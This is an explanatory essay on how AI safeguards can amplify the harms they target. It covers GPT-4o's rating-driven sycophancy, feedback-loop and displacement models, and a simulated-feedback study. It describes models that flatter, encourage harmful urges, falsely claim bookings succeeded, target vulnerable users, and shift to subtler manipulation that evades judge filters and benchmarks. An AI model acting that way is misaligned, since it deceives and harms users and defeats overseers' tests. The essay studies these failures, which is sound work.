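# When AI safeguards help create the harm they are meant to fix

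## What does it mean for a safeguard to help create the harm it targets?

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, including training, filters, product design, testing and rules of use. Many safeguards address outside dangers, such as a user who wants help with a crime. Others address dangers that the developer helped create through the product's design or an earlier safeguard.

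OpenAI encountered a case of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The company withdrew the update within days and began adding tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For GPT-5, its next major model, it also scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training, as the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes.

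The flattery was a self-created harm, meaning a harm that a safeguard targets but that the same system's design, or an earlier safeguard, made more frequent or severe. A harm can fit this definition even if it had other causes or nobody foresaw it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update made it worse.

### A test in four steps

It is easy to call a harm self-created after the fact and harder to show it. A convincing case has to do four things:

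1. Name the harm that the safeguard targets.
2. Name the design choice or earlier safeguard suspected of causing it.
3. Say what would have happened without that choice.
4. Show that the harm returns as a reason for more safeguards.

In the GPT-4o case, the harm is sycophancy and the suspected cause is the rating signal. The sycophancy then led to more safeguards, namely the new tests and the sycophancy score in GPT-5's training. It is less clear what would have happened without the rating signal. The previous version of GPT-4o flattered less, but the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspects that the changes together caused the problem. Comparing the two versions therefore gives evidence against the update as a whole, and only partly against the ratings.

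Claims are usually weakest on this question about the alternative, since any harm that follows a safeguard can look like its effect. Risk analysts ask a similar question about new models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "marginal risk" as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A randomised trial can answer such a question fairly directly, while a simulation or a before-and-after account leaves much more room for other explanations. The same four steps apply to all the suspected loops in AI, but some are supported by experiments, and others are plausible chains with at least one link that nobody has measured.

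### Where the harm begins

Sometimes a developer makes a design choice for some other purpose, such as pleasing users, and later adds a safeguard against the harm that choice causes. The flattery case is an example. Removing the safeguard would make the harm worse, and changing the design is the more lasting remedy.

In other cases the safeguard itself increases the targeted harm by changing what people or models do. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss drug doses, and a person who intends to take the drug anyway turns to a tool that gives no safety advice. If enough people did this and came to more harm than they would have with a careful answer, the safeguard would have increased the harm it was meant to prevent. Loosening or redesigning it could then make people safer. The distinction matters because the two situations can call for opposite remedies.

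Three other problems are easy to confuse with self-created harm.

A safeguard can fail without adding to the harm it targets. Attackers keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally decline, and Bengio and colleagues cite a public effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks. Developers patch the model, and attackers look for new openings. But a filter that stops only half of harmful requests still leaves less harm than no filter, unless its presence attracts more such requests.

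A safeguard may also have drawbacks unrelated to the harm it targets. When an AI refuses a virology student's harmless question, the student loses time and the product becomes less useful. These drawbacks matter when judging whether the safeguard is worth having. They become part of a self-created harm only if they increase the harm the safeguard targets, for example if frustrated students move to unprotected tools and more accidents follow.

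Finally, some harm would have occurred without the safeguard. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) excludes such harm from its definition of sycophancy, which covers a model's agreement with a false belief the user has signalled but not errors that arise even when the user has signalled nothing. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle because it never learned the right one, the error is not sycophancy, and a better rating signal would not necessarily fix it.

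### Loops, and older versions of the idea

In a loop, a system's output changes what people or models do next, and that change alters later outputs. Loops come in two basic kinds. A balancing loop counteracts change, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. A reinforcing loop amplifies change. *Systems Archetype Basics* (Kim and Anderson, 1998) gives the example of anxiety at work leading to mistakes, which lead to more anxiety. The same loop can also reduce mistakes, because less anxiety leads to fewer of them.

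Developers intend a safeguard to work as a balancing loop, in which harm rises, they respond, and harm falls. But the safeguard can add to the harm if the response also sets off a reinforcing loop. Kim and Anderson call this pattern "fixes that fail" and compare it to splashing water on a squeaky wheel. The water quiets the wheel until it evaporates, but it also rusts the metal, so the squeak comes back louder. The owner then uses water again because it worked last time. In their business example, an entrepreneur borrows to cover a cash shortage. The loan solves the problem this month, but interest payments make the shortage worse later, and the entrepreneur borrows again.

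Much of the harm comes from delay. The fix works at first, so people repeat it, and the side effect may appear so much later that nobody connects it to the fix. An evaluation that ends before the side effect appears will therefore record a success. The pattern comes from system dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester founded. Forrester, Dennis and Donella Meadows, and others noticed recurring structures of this sort in the 1960s and 1970s, and Peter Senge later popularized them among managers.

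Long before AI, the sociologist Robert Merton examined why deliberate action so often has results that nobody planned, in his 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He attributed these results partly to ignorance, to errors such as assuming that what worked before will work again, and to the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the direct result so badly that they ignore the others. He also cautioned that unforeseen consequences need not be bad, and that it is difficult to establish which later events an action caused. Later work studied narrower versions of the problem, such as risk compensation, where protected people take more risks, and the ironies of automation, where operators lose skills they still need.

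Iatrogenesis is the medical term for harm caused by treatment. In *Medical Nemesis* (1976), the social critic Ivan Illich distinguished three levels of it: direct injury to patients, the loss of people's capacity to look after themselves, and the erosion of a culture's ways of living with pain and death. Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) applies these levels to AI and gives two medical examples of direct injury. Benzodiazepines relieve anxiety, but withdrawal from them causes anxiety that prompts further use. A patient who catches an infection during hospital treatment then needs treatment for the infection. In the first example, the safeguard is the drug, and it adds to the anxiety it is meant to relieve. In the second, the infection starts in the hospital setting, much as flattery began in a product, and becomes a self-created harm once the hospital introduces infection control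 against it.

Fukui's thesis is much stronger than the analogy. Fukui argues that safety training produces disorder in groups of AI models as part of its normal working, rather than as an occasional side effect. The evidence comes from 262 simulation runs with four commercial models. In one series, a filter censored the models' conversation either visibly or invisibly. The same filter fired more often when it was hidden, and Fukui infers that censorship disturbed the group, which then wrote more of the content that triggered censorship. If that inference is right, this is a loop in the full sense. But the comparison only tests the effect of hiding the filter, and doesn't show what the group would have done without one. The participants were also language models in a closed simulation, so the result is weak evidence about how people behave.

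A companion paper, *Alignment Backfire* (2026), comes closer to the comparison that the four-step test requires. It uses the term "clinical iatrogenesis" only where a safety instruction raises an index of disturbance above the level in an untreated control group. Japanese-language groups given the instruction scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher than those without it. Across 16 languages, however, the index rose in some and fell in others. These mixed results are poor support for the claim that safety training always generates its own disorder, but they are a reason to suspect that a safeguard that works in English may backfire in another language.

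### Ratings, refusals, filters and open-weight models

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This score is called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals affect how the finished model behaves.

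When the scores come from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of the training that follows, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where β is how hard training pushes towards high scores.

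Suppose, as an invented example, that raters choose a flattering answer over an honest correction six times in ten, and that these are the only two answers available. The raters' odds of choosing flattery are 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies the model's own odds of flattering by 1.5 to the power β. A model that began by flattering half the time would flatter 60% of the time at β = 1 and about 88% of the time at β = 5, where training has turned the raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. Bengio and colleagues call positive human feedback a "flawed proxy" for beneficial behaviour, and give the example of a chatbot that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

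A refusal is a response that declines a request, and an over-refusal is one that declines a harmless or legitimate request, such as the virology student's. Developers traditionally trained models either to help as fully as possible or to decline outright, depending on whether the safety policy allowed the prompt. OpenAI found this approach brittle when a user's intention is unclear, especially in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. For GPT-5 it adopted "safe-completions", which focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of sorting requests into good and bad.

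Filters work alongside the model, checking its inputs and outputs and blocking or altering harmful material. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they take extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Filters and refusals act only on exchanges inside one company's product and can't control where the person goes afterwards, a limit that matters a great deal for loops.

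One place to go is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) anyone can download and run on their own computer. Researchers can study these models, small organisations can adapt them to neglected languages, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a user with some skill can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses, creating an uncensored model, and the original developer cannot recall the copies already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to strip out safeguards, but someone who finds a ready-made uncensored model needs neither.

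### Static error rates

Developers often judge safeguards by a static error rate, the share of wrong responses to a fixed set of prompts that do not change in response to the system being tested. OpenAI's "offline evaluation" of sycophancy similarly uses a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic. The score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, gives 26 models the same opening messages, records one reply to each, and reports the fraction of its checks that the replies violate.

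Numbers like these are useful because developers can give every model the same test and repeat it after each change to see whether a known problem has got worse. But a test can become too easy. OpenAI reports that its recent models score almost perfectly on an older set of requests for forbidden content, so that set is no longer a useful measure of progress.

Fixed single prompts also miss behaviour that builds up over time. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) criticises most existing benchmarks for this and gives repeated encouragement of dependence as one example. It cites an experiment in which 15 leading models performed about 39% worse on average across six tasks when they received the same instructions over several turns instead of one. The experiment measured task performance, not harm, but it gives reason to doubt that a model's reply to a single prompt predicts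 how it will behave over a conversation.

Longer tests partly address this problem. *EUDAIMONIA* adds 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation came after the opening turn. But the conversations come from an existing collection, so the user's messages are fixed. These tests therefore can't capture a user returning the next day with a bolder claim after being flattered, or asking another model after a refusal.

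## How can an error rate fall while total harm rises?

An error rate is a fraction, so total harm can rise while the rate falls if use grows enough. Suppose a company's safeguard cuts the share of risky conversations that get a harmful reply from 2% to 1%, while the number of risky conversations triples. The number of harmful replies then rises by half. The safeguard is responsible for that increase only if it caused the growth, for instance by leading people to trust the product with riskier questions.

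Two other routes matter more for harm that safeguards help create. A safeguard can push harm outside the product, or one harmful event can lead to more later. A short formula describes each route.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

Displacement is the movement of users or harmful activity from a protected system to another place. To find its effect on total harm, subtract the harm that refusals prevent from the harm that refused users meet elsewhere. Let *N* be the number of requests that a provider refuses, *h* the average harm per request if the provider had answered, *d* the share of refused users who take the request elsewhere, and *k* the average harm per request there. Total harm then changes by

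*N*(*dk* − *h*)

and it rises when *d* is greater than *h*/*k*.

In an example with invented numbers, the chatbot that refuses to discuss drug doses receives 1,000 questions about them. Careful answers would still lead to 20 injuries, so *h* is 0.02. A tool without safety advice would lead to 80 injuries per 1,000 requests, so *k* is 0.08. The break-even share is 0.02/0.08, or 25%. If 10% of the refused users go to the other tool, injuries fall from 20 to 8. If 40% go, injuries rise to 32, even though the provider's own rate of harmful answers is zero in both cases.

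If the alternative is no more dangerous than the original, *h*/*k* is at least 1 and displacement can't raise total harm. The break-even share falls as the provider's answers get safer. If better safety advice cut *h* from 0.02 to 0.004, refusal would be the worse policy once more than 5% of users left. Refusing is therefore hardest to justify where the provider could give a nearly safe answer.

Averages can mislead because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose that 100 determined users account for all 20 injuries, that only they leave, and that 30 of them are hurt using the other tool. Only 10% of users have left, which is below the 25% threshold, but injuries have risen from 20 to 30. The 25% threshold is wrong for this group because *k* has to be the rate of harm among the people who move. That rate is 0.3, which gives a threshold of about 7%.

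Climate policy has a similar problem, since a factory can escape one country's emissions rules by moving to another. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. In the symbols used here, leakage is *dk*/*h*. Leakage above 100% means the policy has raised the global total. In the drug-dose example, leakage is 40% when a tenth of users leave and 160% when four tenths do.

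A real case close to break-even is the painkiller OxyContin, whose maker introduced a version in 2010 that was harder to abuse. Many users switched to heroin. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after opioid consumption stopped rising, and that they grew more in places where people already had greater access to heroin and opioids. Each opioid death that the new pill prevented was matched by a heroin death, which is leakage of about 100%, although a test of the pill alone would have shown a success.

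Users often have several places to go, and each needs its own *d* and *k*. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to check visitors' ages, and Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking access in most of them. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) followed the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the law. Of the other 50, 30 continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, 10 moved to the sites that ignored the law, and 10 stopped.

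Brown and colleagues measured time, not harm, but their figures show how the formula works with two destinations. If an hour through a VPN does as much harm as it did before, total harm rises only when an hour on a noncompliant site does more than twice as much harm as an hour on a compliant one. Their panel also included only adults, while the laws aim to protect minors, who might respond differently.

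### Harm that leads to more harm

The displacement formula covers a single round of decisions. In a loop, harm in one round also affects the next, as in Bayesian models of belief spirals, where an agreeable chatbot strengthens the belief that a user brings to the following conversation. Let *x*(t) be the number of harmful events in round t, and *b* the number that would arise in every round without the loop. The loop gain *g* is the number of further harmful events that one harmful event causes on average in the next round. Then

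*x*(t+1) = *b* + *g*·*x*(t)

If *g* is between 0 and 1, harm settles where one round equals the next, so *x* = *b* + *gx*, and the long-run level is *b*/(1 − *g*). Following a single event gives the same result. It causes *g* more events, those cause *g*² more, and the chain adds up to 1/(1 − *g*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *b* is 100 harmful events per round and the gain is 0.5. Harm settles at 200. The developer then adds a filter that blocks the most blatant flattery, which cuts *b* by 30% to 70. But users trust the remaining agreement more and act on it more often, which raises the gain to 0.7. Harm settles at 70/0.3, or about 233. A static test measures only the drop in *b*, so the developer sees a 30% improvement while total harm rises about 17%. With this cut in *b*, any gain above 0.65 would have increased total harm.

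Delay makes the mistake harder to catch. If users take three rounds to become more trusting, harm first falls from 200 to 170, 155 and 147.5. Then the gain rises and harm climbs to about 173, 191 and 204, passing its original level in the sixth round. An evaluation that stopped after the third round would show a 26% fall. This is the "fixes that fail" pattern that Kim and Anderson describe.

As *g* approaches 1, the long-run level of harm grows very quickly. Each outside event leads to 2 events in total when *g* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *g* is 1, harm rises by *b* every round. Above 1, each round's increase is larger than the last until something outside the formula, such as running out of users, limits the growth.

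A gain near 1 also makes harm slow to settle, because the remaining distance to the long-run level is multiplied by *g* each round. That distance halves in one round at a gain of 0.5, in about seven rounds at 0.9, and in about 69 at 0.99. A short evaluation is therefore most likely to miss the strongest loops.

The gain can also be negative, which creates the balancing loop that developers hope for. If people who see harm become more careful, each event prevents some later ones, and the total settles below *b*. At a gain of −0.5, 100 outside events per round lead to about 67 harmful events.

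### When a model changes its own data

In some loops, people respond to a deployed model, and the company tests and trains its next model on their responses. Researchers call this performativity. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it was about. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast could still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will equal the outcome it causes. Perdomo and colleagues brought performativity into machine learning in 2020.

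In their framework, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises after a company deploys that model. For a chatbot, D(θ) would include which questions people ask and how often. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss, a penalty for its errors, on data drawn from D. If φ is the previous model, a test on old logs measures Risk(θ, D(φ)). After release the company faces Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is called the performative risk. It breaks down as

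Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is performance on the old data, and the bracket is the effect of changing the data. Suppose an old chatbot gives wrong answers to 5% of its users' questions, and a new version gets only 3% of those same questions wrong. But people trust the new version more and start asking it harder medical questions, so its error rate across all the questions it receives is 6%. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 3% on the old questions but risen from 5% to 6% in actual use. The bracket is the three-percentage-point difference between the new version's error rates on the old questions and in use.

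A company can therefore lower its performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means doing better on the data as they are, and steering means moving the data towards cases where the model does well. If a chatbot refuses so often that risky users give up on it, it has steered its data. Its performative risk may be low, but the measure leaves out what happens to those users elsewhere, so even a test on live traffic can miss displacement.

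Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means training the best model they can on the latest data, deploying it, collecting new data and repeating. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, meaning that no other model has a lower risk on the data that the stable model brings about. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it would itself bring about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a model's own data are enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every other model.

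Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. This movement is the average distance that data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. This β is unrelated to the earlier β, which measured how hard training pushes towards high scores. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its best setting.

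Moving the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point then shifts by at most εβ/γ. The condition that this ratio be below 1 ensures that each round of retraining moves the model closer to the stable point. With a ratio of 0.4, a model that starts 10 units away is at most 4 units away after one round and 1.6 after two.

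A model that retraining no longer changes can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is also the worst. In the simplest version, the model has one parameter θ, and deploying it moves every data point *z* to εθ. The loss is −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ². Retraining treats *z* as fixed and picks θ = β*z*/γ, so θ shrinks by a factor of εβ/γ each round and approaches zero. But the loss after the data have moved, called the performative risk, is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is greater than γ/(2β), this risk is negative everywhere except at θ = 0, so retraining approaches the model with the highest risk.

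The table illustrates this with invented values: β and γ are 1, ε is 0.75, and θ starts at 1. Every loss has 1 added to it to keep the numbers positive.

| Round | Loss of current model | New model's loss on existing data | New model's loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.859 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.956 |

Each new model does better in tests on existing data, but deploying it raises the loss. The tests don't reveal this because they compare models on data that the latest model has already shaped. Miller and colleagues liken stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether those ideas hold up outside. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that even when a model's predictions match the outcomes they cause, including within finely divided groups,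 its performative risk (the loss after deployment) can be as high as possible.

Large neural networks generally lack the bowl-shaped loss that the 2020 theorem assumes, so the condition can't be used to certify a chatbot. Later work relaxes other assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a stability result that holds however the data respond to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable models with exponentially fewer deployments and doesn't require the data to change smoothly. Neither result shows whether the stable model is any good.

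### How strong are real loops?

Static tests measure none of the three quantities needed to answer these questions. Estimating *d* requires following the same people from one product to another, but a provider's logs end when the user leaves. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses chat logs to estimate how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation, but does not estimate where they go next. Search data show the direction of movement better than its size. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google Trends to study searches for compliant sites, noncompliant sites and VPNs after the age-check laws. Brown and colleagues could count hours because their panel members had installed tracking software, which recorded visits even through a VPN, though not in private browsing mode.

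Harm at the destination, *k*, may be even harder to measure, because an open-weight model on someone's own computer need not send records to anyone. The formula also requires *h*, the harm that would have followed if the provider had given an answer it withheld. Criminologists have a related measure, the weighted displacement quotient, which compares changes in a protected area with changes around it.

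*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives a method for estimating the gain, *g*, from only three successive rounds. For the loop formula, this means dividing the second change in harm by the first. In the flattery example without the delay, harm goes from 200 to 210 to 217, so the method gives 7/10, the correct gain of 0.7. The method fails if the background rate or the feedback drifts. In the delayed version, the three rounds around the change in gain (155, 147.5 and 173) give a meaningless −3.4. A product that changes every few weeks could easily produce errors of this kind.

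But many loops are too weak to reverse the result of a static test, because displacement is often partial. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies and found leakage between about −8% and 90%, with a mean of 27%. Leakage can be negative because cleaner technology can spread to places without the policy. One earlier model cited by the IPCC estimated leakage as high as 130% under some assumptions, but other studies considered this unlikely in practice. Leakage also tends to fall as a policy covers more of the world's emissions. If AI safeguards work the same way, displacement should shrink as more providers adopt them, though uncensored models already in circulation would limit the effect.

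If a fix leaves the gain *g* unchanged, a 30% cut in *b* cuts long-run harm by 30% whatever the gain is, and the static test gives the right answer. If the fix also raises the gain, the result depends on how high the gain was to begin with. When the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.15, long-run harm still falls by 26%, but when it rises from 0.9 to 0.95, harm increases by 40%. Before relying on a static rate, a developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of whether the gain is near 0 or near 1.

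Some strong feedback loops correct themselves. Hardt shows that retraining can recover a "stable signal", a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's influence is much larger. If clicks on a platform depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. When the model's influence is too strong for retraining alone to work, developers can penalise large predictions, which lowers the gain. Retraining then recovers the ranking of items by quality, though the absolute scores may be off.

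The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose 20% of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model. Under Hardt's idealised assumptions, only about 11% of the initial gap between the model and human text remains after ten rounds.

But a stable signal can be a bad one. If raters consistently prefer flattery to honest correction, a model retrained on their ratings will settle on flattery.

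## How did training on user approval produce sycophancy, and did the fixes work?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests that ratings can make a real product sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account of how the training went wrong and why several layers of testing failed to stop the release.

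### What happened to GPT-4o

By then OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model it has since retired. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one model. The changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

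OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of the signals, but an invented example shows how adding one signal can weaken another. Suppose a model starts by giving an honest answer half the time and a flattering one the other half. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.5 points higher, and user ratings score the flattering answer 0.8 points higher. Under the idealised training formula given earlier, with β at 2, training on the primary signal alone cuts flattery to 27%. If each signal counts for half of the total score, the flattering answer comes out 0.15 points ahead and the model flatters 57% of the time, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

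The company ran offline evaluations of new models on fixed datasets, had experts try the models by hand, tested for safety problems, and ran a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who got the new model with those of other users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking direct harm. No test before deployment tracked sycophancy, and the offline evaluations generally looked good.

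The A/B test also looked good, but it had a deeper flaw, because OpenAI had added user ratings to the training score and then judged the result partly by ratings. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to pass such a test, and might pass more easily the better it had learned to flatter.

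Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Besides adding sycophancy tests, it promised to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before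 general release.

The original system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. A badly worded instruction could cause flattery even if the reward signal were sound. Retraining the same model without the thumbs data would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison.

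### What OpenAI tests now

Sycophancy fell by 64% in GPT-5 on the offline test described earlier. In early measurements on real traffic, quoted in the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The two methods roughly agree, so the model probably hadn't just learned to handle the test prompts. But both methods score the model's replies, so they can't show whether users made better decisions as a result.

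*GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the drop in blatant flattery but warns that this kind of training could produce flattery that people don't notice. A grader can penalise only the flattery it recognises, so training will favour subtle flattery that the grader misses and that still wins users' approval.

Later models are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report on ChatGPT's default models, has no section on sycophancy. The closest tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users who react to the model over a long conversation. In the self-harm tests, 9.9% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol model's messages broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. Live tests showed no such increase, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

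Both this report and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, also test for emotional reliance among users under 18. That problem overlaps with sycophancy, because people may come to depend on a chatbot that always takes their side. But a model can discourage dependence and still praise a terrible business plan, so a good score for emotional reliance doesn't show that a model avoids sycophancy.

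### Training a model on simulated ratings

To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers need to compare a model before and after training on them, with nothing else changed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison about five months before the GPT-4o update. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

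In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the retrained model in the next round. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, uses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down label for each answer, so it doesn't need people to compare pairs of answers. The experiment covered 128,000 starting conversations in four settings.

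| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do | Starting conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge | 76,800 |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Lie about the booking or discourage the trip | 12,800 |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks | 25,600 |
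| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | 12,800 |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. The same general pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

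These first experiments assumed that every user rewarded bad answers, which is unlikely, especially in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. The vulnerable group had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The rest were independent and rated answers more sensibly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

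A small minority can have this effect because a model that can tell the groups apart scores highest by treating each group in the way that group rewards. An average over all users then hides the problem. If a tester drew 100 users at random from this population, there would be a 13% chance that none was vulnerable. If the sample included the expected two vulnerable users, a model that harmed both would still appear to behave well 98% of the time.

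Companies have often trained models on ratings from paid annotators. Tailoring an answer to the rater is harder in that setting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may have a lot of information about its user. OpenAI said that memory sometimes worsened the effects of GPT-4o's sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

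The experiment shows that training on user ratings can cause manipulation, but not how often it does in real products. The simulated users followed fixed instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the action-advice setting was unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The training also lacked a separate reward for honesty or safety strong enough to counter the ratings, as OpenAI's primary signal had done. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback became better at misleading real people about factual and coding answers.

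### Two fixes and their side effects

The researchers then tried to keep the ratings while preventing the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, but those tests had already missed most of the problem. Training on user ratings often left the scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. With the safety examples, some models scored better than they had before any training on ratings, even though they still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer relying on the public tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

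The second method used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to read the conversations before each round of training and veto the harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a veto for anything above 2. In a fourth version, they trained the model to avoid the vetoed answers instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

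In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the judge let through. In action advice and booking assistance, the judge often missed the harm. The booking results show most clearly how a filter can redirect training. The judge stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, which the judge was less likely to veto.

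Filtering may still have been an improvement. A traveller who wrongly believes that they have a ticket could miss a flight, whereas someone talked out of a trip may lose much less. The study found that filtering changed the manipulation and made it harder to detect, but it didn't compare the total harm, so it doesn't show that filtering made people worse off. The safety data raise a different concern. They improved the model's scores more than its behaviour, so a developer might release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

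### How much sycophancy comes from ratings?

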